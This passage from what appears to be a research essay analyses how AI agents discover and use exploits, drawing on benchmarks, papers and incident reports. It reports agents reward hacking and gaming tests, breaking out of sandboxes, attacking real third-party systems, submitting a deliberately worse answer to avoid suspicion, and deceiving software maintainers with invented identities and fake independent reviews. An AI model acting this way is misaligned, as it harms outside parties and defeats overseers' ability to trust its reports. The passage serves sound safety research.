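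The score also depends on the default distribution it is measured against. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several rival measures, using a default distribution that describes what happens if nobody acts or if the agent takes some default action. For an agent that already knows a lot, the choice of default can change the score enormously. Suppose a 40-character command gets past a login page. Someone typing at random from 64 characters would produce it with probability 1 in 2^240, so finding it scores 240 bits. A model that knows the software might suggest it one time in ten, and with that model as the default, finding it scores 3.3 bits. Yudkowsky noticed the same problem with people, who see a solution as probable when it is obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would find it hard.

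A low number of bits therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe, because the model may hardly have needed to search. In the simplest case, where harmful plans score highest, sampling is likely to find one once the search supplies about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability that a single sample is a harmful plan. A model that knows more needs fewer bits.

Measurement is difficult even with the base policy as the agreed reference. Confirming that a failure is worth 20 bits takes millions of runs. A model that reasons before it acts also compares options within its reasoning, so selection has no clear starting point. Testers could switch the reasoning off, but they would be measuring a different policy. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact values for most real problems.

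### Five ways to search

| Kind of search | Pressure beyond the base policy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | None | What the model already knows |
| Long reasoning with tool feedback | A few bits per informative reply, with no fixed ceiling | Whether the system reveals partial progress |
| Repeated sampling | About log₂ n bits for n attempts | The model must produce the plan at least once |
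| Many agents sharing findings | No fixed ceiling | Whether discoveries reach other agents |
| Training | No fixed ceiling | Whether the reward ever favours the behaviour |

Repetition alone is an inefficient way to search. Eight attempts add 3 bits, 1,000 add about 10, and 20,000 agents working separately add about 14. But a few extra attempts still matter when each has a substantial chance of success. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) draws on about fifteen hacking benchmarks that count attempts differently. Many average the results of single attempts, while others give credit if any of eight or sixteen attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task in 20% of single attempts would pass 83% of the time with eight independent attempts.

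Feedback can take an agent much further. The UK's AI Security Institute tests agents on simulated networks, where they must discover and carry out a sequence of attacks. It lets some runs use 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one of these networks, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

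*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares what reward hacking can reach through selection, weights and prompts. Selection can return only what the model has sampled, while training changes the probability of each output. A language model normally gives any allowed text at least a tiny probability, so training can make a behaviour common even if sampling would practically never have produced it beforehand. But training may never find an exploit that the model's weights could represent. Wahi points out that a search over a larger set of policies can miss what a more structured method finds quickly.

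Prompts are harder to bound because one added line can change a model's behaviour a great deal, while a long addition may do almost nothing. Limiting the size of an edit therefore doesn't limit the change in behaviour. Wahi does not study groups of agents, but a message from another agent has much the same effect because it also adds text to the recipient's input.

These differences make it risky to rank methods by how far they move a model from its base policy. In one of Wahi's examples, the score overrates one of three equally likely outputs. A policy 0.280 nats from the base produces that output less often than the base does, while a policy only 0.013 nats away raises its share from a third to 40%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that, in experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar effect, and advises against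 using divergence to compare the two.

### Flaws in software and permissions

The best evidence of how much today's agents can reach comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic reported thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser. The company considered the model too dangerous for public release and restricted access to roughly 50 organizations, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026).

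*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered network connections, and it depended on an incomplete length check combining with an arithmetic overflow. A thousand runs, costing under $20,000 in total, found this flaw and dozens of others. Anthropic withheld the details of most of the potential flaws the model had found because developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them by the time it published the results.

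Anthropic says some of the flaws had survived decades of human review and millions of automated tests. If a million independent tests miss a flaw, each test probably has less than about three chances in a million of triggering it, so finding the flaw takes at least 18 bits of search relative to those tests. Repeating the search a thousand times provides only 10 bits. The rest must have come from the model's knowledge of code and what it learned during each run. This estimate is rough because automated tests are neither fully random nor independent, but it shows why counting runs understates the amount of search.

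After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to build an attack that exploits it. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were most concerned that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into working components and combine those into complete attacks. It built 181 usable attacks from the flaws it found in the Firefox browser.

Epoch AI's review supports Anthropic's claims more strongly on exploits than on discovery. Epoch AI combined the benchmarks into one index, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. For discovery, it counted the serious flaws publicly recorded in software from 21 notable organizations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, so more spending could explain much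 of the rise. The security startup AISLE claims that some small open models also recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

The model found much less in curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data that other AI tools had already scanned. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite security researchers but saw no entirely new classes of flaw. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps, but the journalist Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

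Good evidence supports the weak reading of the claim for software. Search makes it fairly likely that an agent will find flaws that ordinary use and years of testing missed. These agents were told to look for flaws, and an office agent would not be. But finding a missing permission check can take far less search than finding a memory error in an operating system, and the gym agent needed only one command.

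The evidence does not support the strong claim that an agent will find a harmful route if one exists. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in curl, so the short list of flaws found there could mean that the code has few or that the search missed some. This distinction matters less in practice for a system with many flaws, because an agent needs only one of them.

### Flaws in graders and reward models

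Agents can reach errors in a learned score with much less effort. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. The researchers then selected answers with the smaller models and scored them with the large one. For best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, the gain in the large model's score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence from the base policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. The researchers fitted this curve to results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

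Quality on this curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Since d is the square root of the divergence, the whole gain disappears at four times the divergence that gave the best result. Quality falls gradually after the peak, so stopping slightly too late loses little.

The amount of useful search depends on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a judge of 70 billion parameters. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of the judge's comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The best true quality the reward models achieved grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve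 explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. Growth in proportion to the data explained only 57%.

Their theory explains why extra data helps so slowly. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further search cannot raise this ceiling. With 300,000 comparisons and p equal to 1, its most favourable value, that happens at about 19 bits. Doubling the data adds at most one more bit. An agent can double its number of samples far more cheaply than its developers can collect twice as many human judgements.

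Wahi describes a production system that revised its own prompts. One revision raised the share of explanations that an AI judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change. A single change of wording affected every answer, so the system did not need to sample thousands of answers to get this increase.

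The weak reading therefore holds for learned scores at levels of search that are already practical. Aouad and colleagues used a model as the judge and have not yet tested the result with human preferences, so the thresholds may differ. But the general pattern has appeared in experiments four years apart. When the grader is a program that an agent can edit or crash, its flaws are ordinary software flaws, and the evidence on Mythos Preview applies.

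The strong reading fails because searching for a high score is different from searching for the grader's worst mistake. Wahi notes that a score that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so selecting with it does no harm. The experiments also measured average quality, so they provide little evidence about whether any answer was dangerous.

### Inputs that break a neural network

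Neural networks can fail badly on unusual inputs, and the attack on KataGo mentioned earlier is among the clearest examples. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a new network from scratch by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The new network could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, and it learned only from its own moves. As it improved, the researchers matched it against stronger versions of KataGo.

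The resulting opponent lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture. The attack won 72% of 50 games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which would take more than an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware. The opponent still loses to human amateurs, so it hasn't learned to play Go well in general.

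This is weak evidence that such failures happen without an attacker. KataGo had trained by playing itself, which tends to remove exploits that are easy to find. Players had used it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. The opponent found the weakness because it scored better when this particular network failed, and it could practise on a copy of the network. KataGo's own search had neither advantage, since it was designed to avoid losing.

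Defences mostly forced the attackers to search again. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a new version that examined 32 positions per move. After more training, the opponent won 47% of games against that version when it examined 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a later opponent that won 56% of games against an even newer version of KataGo that examined 65,536 positions per move.

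However, the opponent was rewarded only for winning at Go, a harmless goal. Any agent that trains at length against a fixed network gets similar feedback, including a language model that trains against a reward model. An agent doesn't always need that much training. Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, found that attacks on text classifiers succeed predictably more often as attackers use more computing power. Adding random text until something worked was surprisingly effective against some models. One of the classifiers was a spam filter, and an agent that rewords an email until the filter accepts it would be doing a mild version of the same search.

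For this network, the weak reading holds when the agent can test it repeatedly and gains from the network's mistakes. The KataGo results don't support the weak reading for an agent that only uses a network in its own planning. They don't support the strong reading either, because each search found one usable weakness and nobody showed that it was the worst one.

### How the worst case grows with ordinary queries

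Failures can also occur when nobody adapts inputs to cause them, because a model answers so many queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked whether a small test could predict the worst of these failures. They estimated the probability that the model would respond to each query with a given unwanted behaviour, then examined how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.

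"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" reports a pattern in how likely different queries are to produce a given behaviour. If only one query in n has a probability above Q(n), then −log Q(n) roughly follows a power law in n. Suppose the worst of 100 queries, the one most likely to produce the behaviour, does so once in a million answers, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. In base 10, −log Q(n) has fallen from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two thirds. The worst of 10,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about once in 460 answers, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who sent the first 1,000 queries once each would have at most a 10% chance of seeing it.

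In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to obtain instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers fitted their line to the ten riskiest queries in a test set of 100 to 1,000, then forecast how risky the worst of up to 90,000 later queries would be. With 900 test queries and 90,000 later ones, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk more than twice as often.

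Those queries imitate people trying to misuse a model, but another experiment comes closer to failure without an attacker. Jones and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the same model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer had an average error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A multiple-choice answer may not predict what an agent would do with real tools.

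*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) develops a way to estimate the risk of each query with less compute. It also forecasts the chance that at least one of n new queries will exceed a chosen level of risk. The savings matter for agents because running a long task thousands of times to measure one failure rate takes a lot of compute.

These forecasts fit the weak reading. A behaviour too rare to appear in a small test can become likely at scale, and developers can partly predict the rate. The forecasts don't support the strong reading, because the worst query in a large sample is only the worst of those drawn. Jones and colleagues also note that deliberately optimizing for a failure can find cases too rare to matter in practice and miss others because the search gets stuck or is aimed at the wrong place.

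The tests covered increases of at most a thousandfold, with queries from the same source before and after. An agent that reads each refusal and changes its next request is no longer drawing from that source. A forecast based on independent queries could then be far too low, for the same reason that the np bound fails once an agent learns between attempts.

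## How exploit discovery changes with capability, training and compute

Those forecasts assume that the model stays the same, but developers release new models every few months. A new model may find more flaws than its predecessor but be less likely to use them, so whether exploits appear to be becoming more common depends on whether researchers count the flaws that models find or the ones they use.

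### Four quantities

Discussions of the trend often confuse four quantities:

- *Attempt rate*: the share of runs in which an agent tries an exploit.
- *Variety*: the number of distinct exploits it finds.
- *Success rate*: the share of attempts that work.
- *Severity*: the harm that each exploit does.

If failed attempts do no harm, the expected harm per run is the attempt rate times the success rate times the average severity of a successful exploit. Here is how that works out for two invented models:

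| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 20% | 2% |
| Success rate | 5% | 50% |
| Average severity | $100 | $10,000 |
| Expected harm per run | $1 | $100 |

The newer model tries exploits a tenth as often, but its expected harm is 100 times higher. Both models complete an exploit in 1% of runs, so a tester who counted only successful exploits would see no change.

The attempt rate can fall while severity rises because they have different causes. The attempt rate depends mostly on what training has rewarded and on whether the agent needs a shortcut. Severity depends on what the agent can access and how far it can get once an exploit works, and both tend to grow as people trust more capable agents with more important work. Average severity can also rise without the agent gaining any new skill. Suppose an agent makes 90 trivial attempts and 10 serious ones, and further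 training eliminates the trivial ones. The attempt rate falls by 90% and the average attempt becomes much more serious, although serious attempts are as common as before.

The variety of exploits determines how much defenders gain by fixing a flaw, although it does not appear in the formula. If every attempt uses the same flaw, one repair stops them all. The variety testers see also depends on how many runs they watch. If there are 100 possible exploits and each occurs in one run in 1,000, testers can expect to see about ten different ones in 100 runs and 63 in 1,000 runs. Comparing the variety of two models therefore only makes sense for equal numbers of runs.

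Rates also depend on which runs researchers include. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. They happened during hacking tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, which gives a rate of one in 120 million. But an earlier search had found three of the four among roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. This second rate is the better guide to agents that do hacking work with internet access.

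### Comparisons across models

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often agents tried to cheat in its own hacking tests. In each test, an agent has to find a hidden flag in a simulated environment, using only the systems and methods that the task's rules allow. A language model read the record of each run and marked actions that broke the rules.

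All five models tried to cheat in some of their runs. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the test software to see whether it would leak the answer. More capable models did not cheat noticeably more or less often. AISI infers that the rate depends on the details of a model's training as well as its raw ability. That is plausible, but with five models, only a very strong correlation between capability and cheating (above about 0.88) would be statistically significant.

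AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitoring model may miss some attempts. Asking the models would not reliably identify the missed attempts, since they didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

A model working on a misconfigured task that was impossible to solve wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. AISI also warns that cheating could have worse consequences even if it doesn't become more frequent, because more capable models may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect.

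In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) tested whether newer models cheat more or less than older ones. They gave ten models 154 hard programming problems and left the test files accessible, so an agent could cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or by editing the tests. Overall, newer models did not cheat significantly more or less than older ones, though among Anthropic's reasoning models the rate fell as ability rose. The problems did not get harder as the models improved, so Gabor and colleagues could not rule out that newer models cheat on harder tasks instead.

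Stronger models did better in a test by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026). *SpecBench* gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a program that reads a data format to the core of an operating system. Agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables or group rows, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

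Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, and models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had smaller gaps. This is weak evidence that stronger models exploit flaws less often, because poor design also produces a gap. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had written features that worked separately but failed together. The smaller gaps may therefore mostly reflect better programming.

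The gap also grew with task size. For every tenfold increase in lines of code, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points, although size alone predicted it only roughly (R² = 0.21). METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) also reports cheating on long tasks. Users tend to give stronger models longer tasks, so a model with a smaller gap on any given task could still have a larger one in everyday use.

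### More search on the same task

Zhao and colleagues tested whether more search would close the gap by wrapping each agent in an outer program that repeatedly prompted it for revisions and selected which version to develop next. The gap persisted with more steps, even though the agents had more time to fix flawed early drafts, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

In one run, an agent had to write a compiler for the C programming language. The search produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The agent also wrote a version that looked up precomputed answers to the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The outer program compared only visible scores, so it selected the lookup version and discarded the genuine compiler.

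Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task, where the agent struggled to satisfy so many tests at once. More search may help when the agent can build what the tests require, but otherwise it gives the agent more chances to find something that only passes the tests. In the Hugging Face case, too, OpenAI found that models given more time were more likely to probe their sandboxes.

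### A steep fall between two versions

Attempt rates can also drop quickly. Anthropic tests whether its models use files or credentials from outside a sandbox that it has deliberately weakened. Pogorelec (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, and Opus 5.5, another recent model, in 3.3% (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

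Mythos models became better at finding flaws in the meantime. A Mozilla engineer told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery figures in scans of Firefox. Anthropic also tested how many of 1,829 known vulnerabilities its models could find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, while Opus 5.5, running without its safeguards, found 81.3%, or about 150 fewer. The two models had almost the same attempt rate in the sandbox tests. Developers can evidently make a model better at finding exploits on request while making it less likely to use them unasked.

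A rate of 3.1% is still high for an agent that works all day. In 100 independent scenarios like these, the chance of at least one violation would be about 96%. But these scenarios are more tempting than ordinary work. For Mythos 5.1, the version in between, Anthropic found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. An outside tester still saw that model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

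Some of the fall may come from models recognising tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity. These readings linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little indication of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

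Awareness at that level could not explain the whole fall. Even if every test-aware run avoided the exploit and all other runs kept Mythos 5's rate of 39%, the overall rate would still be about 22%. But the audits were separate from the sandbox tests, where awareness may have been more common.

### How training changes the rate

Training can also raise exploit rates. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by K. Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised them from 0.6% to 13.9%. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked such a rise during training. They trained language models on programming problems using a flawed test with three loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that counted as equal to any answer. A complete test, not used for the reward, checked whether the program really worked. They counted a program as a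 hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed test and less than 10% on the complete one.

They also questioned a 14-billion-parameter model at intervals during training. By about step 27 it could often judge whether a program was correct, by step 47 it could predict whether the flawed test would accept the program, and by step 103 it could explain how to exploit the difference. Sustained hacking, in at least 25% of attempts, began only around step 164.

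These abilities predicted later hacking. The researchers compared versions of the model that were all still hacking in fewer than 5% of attempts. Twenty training steps later, the hack rate was 5% for versions in which the three abilities had rarely appeared together and 37% for those in which they often had. A low hack rate partway through training is therefore poor evidence that the rate will stay low.

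Larger models hacked more. With the same training, the hacking rate reached 8% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% in one with 7 billion and 65% in one with 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold, although three sizes from one model family are too few to locate it exactly. The pattern fits the reach premise, because training cannot reinforce an exploit that the model is too weak to find.

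The result seems to conflict with the smaller gaps that Zhao and colleagues found in stronger models, but the settings differ. Beigi and colleagues rewarded every successful hack and did nothing to discourage hacking, whereas developers usually give released models further training in how to behave.

A model can hack less often and still have the ability. At step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of the model to rewards from the complete test. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but when asked, it could still explain the exploits almost as often as before. When they brought back the flawed test, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps instead of 164. In other copies, they closed two of the three loopholes, and the model switched to the third. If released models behave similarly, a low hack rate like Mythos 5.2's could rise again after more training on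 flawed tests.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, to help developers predict when hacking will become dominant before they pay for a training run. For each problem, it tracks the probability that an attempt is correct, a hack or something else. It learns from earlier runs how the outcome of one attempt changes those probabilities across all the problems. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict when hacks would make up half of all attempts in a model with 4 billion.

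SimHack's predictions of the typical starting point were off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates based on five real runs of the larger model. But SimHack needs earlier runs on the same pool of problems where the hacking has already appeared, so it cannot predict an exploit that nobody has seen.

Deng and colleagues found that hacking could take over sooner when more computing power was used to make more attempts at each problem, presumably because a rare exploit was more likely to turn up. An exploit with a one-in-1,000 chance per attempt appears in about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts and 6.2% of groups of 64. Putting easy problems before hard ones also made hacking take over sooner than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct answers to the hard problems at the end were too rare to compete with hacks. When they used SimHack to choose the order, hacking took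 nearly twice as long to take over as under four standard orders.

Training may also change what a model aims for. As described earlier, Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 paid more attention to what they believed their grader wanted. When the late version believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, it broke its promise to a supervisor about as often as it had before the researchers taught it anything about the grader. It may therefore already have been assuming that the grader rewarded finishing the task.

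Attempt rates are harder to interpret when a model seeks reward, because it has a reason to avoid exploits whenever it expects the grader to penalise them. It may also hide the exploits it does use. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A tester who looked only for implausibly good results would have missed this exploit.

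More varied training may favour reward-seeking. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 rewarded attempts, split evenly across environments. Training could reinforce a shortcut that works in only one environment up to 10,000 times if there are ten environments, but only 100 times if there are 1,000. The strategy of working out what the grader rewards applies in every environment, so it could earn reward on all 100,000 attempts in either case.

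In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, the relationship between the starting probability of reward-seeking and the training variety needed to offset a low one is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) likewise predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Both predictions come from mathematical models. The o3 experiment shows that reward-seeking grew during one training run, but not that variety caused the growth.

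### Less need to cheat

A stronger model may cheat less because it can solve more tasks honestly. Suppose a model tries an exploit only after failing to solve a task honestly. If it solves a share c of tasks honestly and tries an exploit on a share w of the rest, its attempt rate across all tasks is (1 − c)w. A weak model that solves 40% of tasks and cheats on 10% of its failures has an attempt rate of 6%. A strong model that solves 90% and cheats on 30% of its failures has a rate of 3%. The strong model cheats half as often overall, although it is three times as likely to cheat after failing. If it solved only 40% of a harder set of tasks and still cheated on 30% of its failures, its attempt rate would be 18%.

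Faulty problems in the *EvilGenie* set show how much need can matter. In nine of the 154 problems, the tests contradicted the instructions or accepted only one of several valid answers, so an honest solution could easily fail. Gabor and colleagues recorded how often three commercial coding agents copied expected answers into their programs:

| Agent | 145 sound problems | 9 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
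| OpenAI's Codex | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Google's Gemini CLI | 0% | 22.2% |

Codex cheated on four of the nine problems, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%. Still, the same agents cheated far more often on the same kind of work when an honest solution might not pass. Roth and colleagues saw a similar effect in most models when they made their text games harder.

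The same reasoning applies to AISI's result. If the more capable models solved more of the tasks honestly, a flat attempt rate would mean they cheated more often on the tasks they could not solve.

An experiment could remove this confound by matching task difficulty to each model. Researchers would first block every known exploit and run each model many times on a large pool of tasks, to learn how often it solves each one honestly. They would then give each model its own set of tasks, with equal numbers that it solves about 0%, 20%, 50% and 90% of the time, and run the models again with the exploits reopened. If stronger models still tried to use exploits less often on tasks with the same honest success rate, that would mean they are less inclined to cheat. If the difference disappeared, it had arisen only because stronger models had less need to cheat.

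Matching the tasks would not make the exploits equally easy to find. To address this, researchers could plant the same exploits in every task and describe them to the agent in half of the runs. The runs with a description would measure the agent's inclination to use the exploits, and comparing them with the other runs would show how much exploit use depends on finding them. Repeating the experiment with larger budgets would show the effect of extra search.

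Researchers could measure severity by having each exploit damage a simulated third party and assigning a harm score in advance to every deleted record or leaked password. They would also need to check whether the models recognised the simulation. The experiment would need many runs, because distinguishing an attempt rate of 2% from one of 4% at the usual 5% significance and 80% power takes about 1,100 runs per model at each level of difficulty.

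No study has yet measured all four quantities in successive models while holding difficulty fixed relative to ability. The largest gap is severity. Researchers have measured attempts, successful hacks and differences between test scores, but they have not measured the harm each exploit does on a comparable scale, so nobody knows whether the expected harm per run is rising or falling, even for models whose attempt rate has dropped more than tenfold.

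## What it means for an agent to act without malice

Counts of attempts and losses don't show what the agent was trying to do. After OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wrote that there was "no malicious intent on their part" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He was referring to OpenAI, not the agents. Whether the agents themselves acted without malice depends on how much bad behaviour the phrase "without malice" can cover.

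### Four steps short of malice

Malice here means aiming at harm, either for its own sake or as part of a hostile goal such as crippling a rival. An agent can behave badly in several ways that fall short of this:

1. *Unaware*: the agent crosses a limit without registering that there is one.
2. *Aware but indifferent*: it sees signs that it may be crossing a limit or hurting someone, and they make no difference to what it does.
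3. *Knowingly out of scope*: it concludes that nobody has permitted the action and goes ahead.
4. *Deceiving as a means*: it gives someone a false belief because that helps with the task.
5. *Aiming at harm*: the harm is part of what it wants.

Suppose the agent also has a harmless and slightly better way to finish the task. An agent on any of the first four steps would switch to it, because the harm is not part of its goal, but an agent on the fifth step might not.

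Strictly, "without malice" covers the first four steps, although few people would describe someone who invents false identities to trick a stranger that way. "Misaligned" applies much earlier, since Anthropic uses it for recklessness, which is roughly the second step. Only the first step is clearly a mistake as Shah and colleagues use the word.

The scale combines what an agent knows with what it does, and these can fall on different steps. An agent that lies to a real person while believing the person is a character in an exercise would be on the fourth step for its conduct and perhaps the first for its knowledge.

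### The UK institute's incident

In July 2026 the UK's AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to solve a hacking challenge. It did 122 runs across seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full capabilities. On July 28 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and they stopped every run within an hour.

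AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on August 4, counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 runs, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These rates are hard to interpret because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. A single agent also took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort.

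Willison (2026) reproduces parts of AISI's technical report on that effort. The agent searched the web for words from its challenge, found a public software project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise, and proposed a change containing malicious code. It looked up the project's maintainers and wrote to them under invented names. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then used a second account to claim that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and used the first account to thank the second for its independent check.

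The agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant.

If the project had nothing to do with the exercise, the attack could not have helped the agent even if the maintainer had accepted the code. As with the nonexistent check in the Hugging Face case, the harmful route only had to look useful for the agent to take it.

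AISI says the agent did all this to complete its task. Nobody had instructed it to deceive, and deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that no solution existed within the rules. This doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

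"By-product" fairly describes where the deception came from, but it makes the deception sound incidental, when the false reviewer was a step in the agent's plan. A summary of the agent's reasoning shows that it decided to post the second account's comment a few minutes after its own denial so that the comment would pass for independent feedback.

### Did the agent think it was fiction?

AISI cannot say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed.

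Anthropic has studied the same question in the same model. In one of its own four incidents, Mythos 5, which had been told it had no internet access, published a malicious software package. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described all of this as a simulation. Anthropic then reran parts of the episode to test how far that description could be trusted.

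When separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at the outputs from the incident one at a time, they judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly said so in its reasoning for about 1%. Another experiment came close to directly measuring the model's indifference to whether its target was real. Researchers reran the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

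When the researchers added a line explicitly stating that the machine was on the public internet, the model no longer uploaded the package by its original route in any rerun, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it. This is hard to reconcile with malice, because an agent that wanted to do damage would have no reason to stop after learning that the damage would be real.

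Two other Anthropic incidents support the same conclusion. An unreleased research model attacked outside systems after its assigned target shut down. When researchers replayed the shutdown and offered the model a way to end a broken task without penalty, it took the offer every time, within four turns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried eight times to give up. A fault in the test software kept it from quitting, and it then broke into a third party's machine.

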